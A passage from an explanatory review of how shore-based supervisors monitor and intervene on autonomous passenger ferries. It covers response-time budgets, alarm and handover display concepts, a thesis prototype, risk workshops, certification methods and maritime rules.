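| Software detects the danger and raises a warning | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Supervisor notices the warning | 2 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Supervisor understands the situation | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Supervisor decides and orders a stop | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Order reaches the ferry and it stops | 22 seconds | 22 seconds |
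| Total | 52 seconds | 80 seconds |

The busy supervisor has ten seconds to spare. If the supervisor must first finish a 40-second task on the other ferry, the total rises to 120 seconds and this one stops half a minute too late. The software could raise the warning earlier, but this would add false alarms because forecasts further ahead are less certain. Alternatively, the ferry could stop by itself if no order arrives in time.

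Which ferry the supervisor handles first can matter as much as how quickly they respond. Suppose the screen shows two warnings, and the supervisor needs 40 seconds to understand and decide on each. Ferry A will meet a sailing boat in 90 seconds and needs 22 seconds to stop, so the supervisor has to order it to stop within 68 seconds. Ferry B has a higher risk reading because it carries more passengers, but it will not reach its hazard for four minutes. Starting with A leaves time for both, while starting with B delays the order for A to 80 seconds, which is 12 seconds too late.

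A display that ranks ferries only by risk puts ferry B at the top. The display should also show how long the supervisor has left to decide for each ferry. If two deadlines are so close that the supervisor can meet only one, the ferry with the worse expected outcome should come first, and the other has to rely on its automatic stop.

### Porathe's display for getting back into the loop

Understanding the situation takes a busy supervisor longer than any other step, and it is the step a display can shorten most. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe proposes a "quickly getting into the loop display" to shorten it. Being in the loop means following the automation closely enough to intervene. The display opens when an alarm sounds and is meant to show the present situation at a glance, show the automation's interpretation of it and planned actions, and provide simple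 controls for overriding the automation.

The 2022 sketch shows how this might look when another vessel approaches from the port side and fails to give way as the rules require:

- An icon at the top left shows the type of problem. For a close encounter, it also shows the other ship's type and size, and the angle from which someone on board would see it.
- A clock counts down the time until the automation acts, which is 36 seconds in the example.
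- A weather symbol combines visibility, daylight, wind and current. Visibility matters because different collision rules apply in fog.
- A short text gives the problem, the rule that applies and the action the automation is preparing. The operator can order that action at once.
- A chart or camera picture shows the encounter.
- The border of the screen is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm.

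If nobody responds, the automation carries out its plan. Porathe considers this essential, because the operator may be busy or the communication link may fail. It also means that if the operator does nothing, the effect is the same as accepting the plan.

Porathe wants the display to support decisions over the next one to ten minutes and says operators should not have to make split-second ones, but the clock in the example sketch allows only 36 seconds. In the time budget above, a busy supervisor needs 55 seconds from the warning to the order. If the display cut the time needed to understand the situation from 30 seconds to 10, the supervisor would need 35 seconds, one second less than the clock allows.

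Porathe also shows how a supervisor might choose a different manoeuvre on a control panel proposed for a small ferry in Trondheim. A solid green line on the map marks the route the automation has chosen, dashed green lines mark other routes that follow the collision rules, and yellow and red lines mark routes that break them. The supervisor clicks a line to select it. Because the colours stand for compliance with the rules, a supervisor used to risk maps could mistake a green route for the lowest-risk one.

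### Alarms and handover

Porathe (2023) argues in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that automation must never disengage and leave the ship to an unprepared operator. His earlier paper illustrates the danger with Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, and the automatic flight system handed the aircraft to pilots who could not make sense of their displays.

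How much warning an operator needs depends on what the operator has been doing. Porathe finds that it could be either "six seconds or six minutes". An officer already following an encounter may need only seconds, while someone who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes. He therefore suggests operator readiness levels. A schedule would assign each operator a level for part of the shift, and the automation would set the warning time by that level. An operator bringing one ship into port could get a late warning, while one watching six ships at sea would need a much earlier one.

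The scheme depends on the automation recognising trouble early enough. A schedule can also be wrong about whether an operator is available. An operator assigned to one ship may be on the telephone, so the software would need some sign that the operator has seen the warning, such as a button press.

Automatic safety functions need an override too. In March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board. Its engines had shut down automatically because lubricating oil pressure was low. This protected them from damage, but the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted them. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown, because sheltered water was only about half an hour away. His argument relies on an interim accident report. Because the ship had a crew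 on board, the case supports providing an override but doesn't support any particular remote display.

Supervisors who rarely steer by hand lose the skill, so Porathe suggests that they take over by setting a heading and speed or dragging a point on the planned route, and use a joystick only in emergencies.

Porathe proposes running a copy of the ship's decision software ashore to cover short breaks in communication. The copy would receive the same data as the ship and, if the link failed, continue to predict what the ship was doing. He acknowledges that the prediction soon goes out of date. It would also omit any boat that appeared after the link failed. A control room that used the copy would have to mark the picture clearly as simulated.

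None of the three papers reports a test. Porathe developed the first concept without interviews or focus groups because of pandemic restrictions, and the later papers present a sketch and a set of ideas for further work. Veitch's experiment supports the general claim that decision support helps people who take over a vessel. The transparency experiments suggest that showing the automation's plan helps people understand it but does not reliably help them catch its mistakes. None of these experiments shows how many seconds this display would save.

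### A control room for ferries in Gothenburg

In the Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, Yang (2026) designed a workstation for one person supervising five ferries on Gothenburg's river. Some would shuttle along a fixed route, and others would come at passengers' request. Each would still have safety crew on board.

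Yang began with four interviews or discussions of about 45 minutes each with experts and people involved in the project. They went through situations such as docking and departure, and considered what would change if the person in charge were ashore. Yang drew four needs from them:

- Supervisors need related evidence in one place. To judge whether a ferry can leave, they may have to check the berth, the route, the passengers and the crew's report.
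- They need to know which ferry to look at first. Identical panels for every ferry would leave them to work this out themselves.
- They need the reason for a recommendation and its consequences before they accept it.
- They need to know who is responsible for what. The crew checks that a ferry is ready to leave, and the supervisor can stop it but does not have to approve every departure.

The design separates monitoring the ferries from commanding them. A wide screen shows all the ferries on a map of the river, and a second large screen shows one problem at a time, with the evidence, the system's recommendation and the possible responses. Five smaller screens each show one ferry and have no command buttons. An earlier draft had command buttons on several screens, which made it unclear where the supervisor should act.

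Each event gets one of four levels, which determine both its colour and the supervisor's task:

| Level | Colour | Supervisor's task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info | Blue | Know about it | Ferry has docked |
| Caution | Yellow | Watch | Minor delay |
| Warning | Orange | Decide soon | Sensors disagree |
| Critical | Red | Act now | Imminent collision |

Linking each colour to a task removes much of the ambiguity of an ordinary traffic light, but only within one control room. Yellow means "watch" in this scheme, whereas in Porathe's sketch it only marks information.

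The levels describe urgency, not a computed probability of harm. Yang says that priority should also depend on time pressure, passengers, berths and the effect on the service, but leaves the calculations to the underlying ferry system. Someone still has to decide how to weigh these factors and make sure that the display never hides a ferry in danger behind one that is badly delayed.

Two people from the ferry project reviewed the finished prototype. They went through scenarios with normal operation, a technical fault, a passenger who needed help and an emergency. At certain points they answered questions about what was happening, why it mattered and what might happen next. The questions followed a standard test of situation awareness, but without the live simulation that the full test requires.

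Both reviewers understood the general layout. Their criticisms were more useful than their approval:

- Some information about the same situation did not match between the two large screens.
- The meaning of some colours was unclear, because alerts, vessel status and highlighting all used colour.
- The time predictions were hard to interpret. Yang proposes countdowns and statements of what a delay will affect.
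- Raw technical values meant little. A signal delay of 28 milliseconds would be easier to use as "stable" or "degraded".
- Some panels that only displayed information looked like buttons, and some buttons did not stand out.

If the screens did not match, the supervisor would need extra time to check whether both showed the same event. Two reviewers were enough to find such faults, but their review could not show whether the design helps a supervisor choose the right ferry in time, because nobody measured response times or compared the design with another. Both reviewers already knew the project, so a newcomer might have found more problems. Yang presents the prototype as a basis for simulator tests, not as a validated system.

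### Testing a control room before it opens

A company can find missing information and unclear responsibilities without a simulator by bringing together the control room's designers and the people who will run it. Hoem, Rødseth and Johnsen (2021) proposed using CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis) for this in *Adopting the CRIOP Framework as an Interdisciplinary Risk Analysis Method*. *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries* (Park, Johnsen and colleagues, 2025) describes CRIOP's first use on a control room for autonomous ships. The control room was planned for MF Estelle, a passenger ferry that started service in Stockholm in 2023.

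The ferry's operator took part in the workshop, which combined a checklist with a scenario analysis, where the group follows an event step by step. For a fire on board, the group might ask which alarm the supervisor gets, whether a camera shows the right cabin, who speaks to the passengers and who watches the other ferries. If nobody can answer the last question, the group has found a fault before anyone builds the control room.

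Park and colleagues report that the workshop identified a need for task analysis, suitable alarms and cameras, and good communication with passengers and emergency centres. The critical scenarios included a fire on the ferry, a collision in heavy traffic and a fire in the control room. A control room fire is especially serious with several vehicles because it could leave them all unsupervised at once.

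A walkthrough cannot measure response times, because participants already know that something is about to happen. Measuring them requires simulator trials in which the supervisor is busy with one ferry when another needs help. The trials should also include warnings that need no action. Slow responses matter more than the average. If supervisors have 65 seconds to give an order and take 55 on average, but one response in ten takes 75 seconds, one order in ten will be late.

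Simulators can also show that equipment doesn't suit the job. Saghafian and colleagues describe a study by Man and colleagues in which people monitored six cargo ships from shore with ordinary charts, radar and cameras. These tools hadn't been adapted for use ashore, and they reduced the participants' awareness and slowed their decisions. They also made participants more likely to accept the automation's output without checking it, so copying a ship's bridge onto shore screens is a poor way to start.

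The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned a risk-based assessment tool that connects such results to the safety case for a whole ship. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) outlines the method, which has five parts and 19 steps. The steps begin with describing what the automation does, then cover identifying hazards, analysing the measures against them, and assessing and controlling the risk.

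The tool rates each scenario by how bad the worst outcome would be, how well the safeguards work and how often the ship is in conditions that make the scenario possible. It puts less weight on the probability of systematic failures, such as software faults. This weighting is sensible for new systems with little accident data.

The tool treats the control room as one of the safeguards. Assessors identify the scenarios in which the supervisor must intervene and the information the supervisor needs, and they account for response time and workload. Suppose a ferry's radar fails in fog and the supervisor has 40 seconds to order a stop. If trials show that a supervisor with five ferries needs 55 seconds, the assessors should rely little on the supervisor as a safeguard in that scenario. The company then has to provide an earlier warning, assign fewer ferries to each person or make the ferry stop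 by itself.

According to Neurohr and colleagues, safety assessments usually treat the control room as part of each ship, and only a few studies of autonomous ships cover it explicitly. They propose a shared database of technical and human hazards, so that assessors could reuse earlier work when a control room takes on another type of ship. Each new combination of ships would still need its own time budget, because a display that works with two ferries might fail with five.

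### What the BOAUT trials found

A supervisor has to tell whether an autonomous ship has left its planned route for a good reason, such as avoiding a boat, or because of a faulty sensor. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* describes a project on whether operators ashore can do this in time. The team defined the conditions for monitoring ships near the coast, tested the definition in simulations and real conditions, and held trials with maritime practitioners.

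According to the project's web page, the team "demonstrated and validated" how operators can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to act, but the page gives no detection rate, response time or number of participants. The results it lists are more modest: a concept of how a control room could contribute to safety, some methods and scenarios for testing it, and concerns from the trials. BOAUT is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong in a control room than of how well operators detect deviations.

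People may blame operators for accidents that the operators had no meaningful chance to prevent. With Porathe's 36-second clock, for example, an accident investigator could find that the warning appeared and the operator did nothing, although no busy operator could have understood the warning in time. A log of when each warning appeared and what else the operator was doing would help prevent this.

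The practitioners also asked how an operator can correct the automation without taking full control. For example, a supervisor who knows that a boat is anchored could tell the software, and the ferry could then plan its own route around the boat. They were also concerned about how to use information from unverified sources, such as a call from a member of the public. A display could show such a report with its source and keep it out of the risk calculation until somebody has checked it.

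### What the rules require

The International Maritime Organization has been developing a code for autonomous ships. In 2025, Neurohr and colleagues described it as non-mandatory and on track to be completed in 2026. The code is goal-based, meaning it sets performance standards instead of prescribing particular equipment. Under it, a company would have to show that its supervisors can do their job, and two control rooms could meet the same goal with different displays.

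Classification societies, which certify the design and condition of ships, have their own rules. DNV added a class for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2024 and expects them to be at least as safe as conventional ones. Its standard for remote operators covers skills in communication, navigation, machinery and cargo. A display and its user need approval together, because a screen that is clear to a trained navigator may confuse someone without that training.

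Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether it applies to a particular ferry depends first on how the Act classifies the ferry's software.

### Design requirements and their evidence

The evidence supports some general requirements for a control room with several vehicles, but it does not yet show that a computed risk value, as opposed to a clear warning with a deadline, helps a supervisor choose between the vehicles.

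| Requirement | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rank vessels by the time left to decide as well as by risk | The time budget; interviews by Yang | Sound reasoning, no direct test |
| Provide decision support at takeover | Veitch's experiment, as described by Saghafian and colleagues | One simulator study with 32 people |
| Adapt ship's instruments for use ashore | Man's study, in the same review | One study of monitoring six ships |
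| Show the problem, the planned action and the time until it starts | Concept by Porathe; interviews by Yang | Untested as a complete display |
| Have the vessel act safely if nobody responds | Argument by Porathe from busy operators and lost links | Strong argument, no trial |
| Use the same colours and labels on every screen, and make buttons look different from information | Review of Yang's prototype | Two reviewers, but the faults are plain |
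| Let supervisors correct the automation without taking full control | Practitioners' concerns in the trials by University of York | A recognised need, no proven design |
| Count the supervisor as a safeguard only if there is enough time and information to act | The European Maritime Safety Agency's tool, as outlined by Neurohr and colleagues | An assessment principle, not an experimental result |
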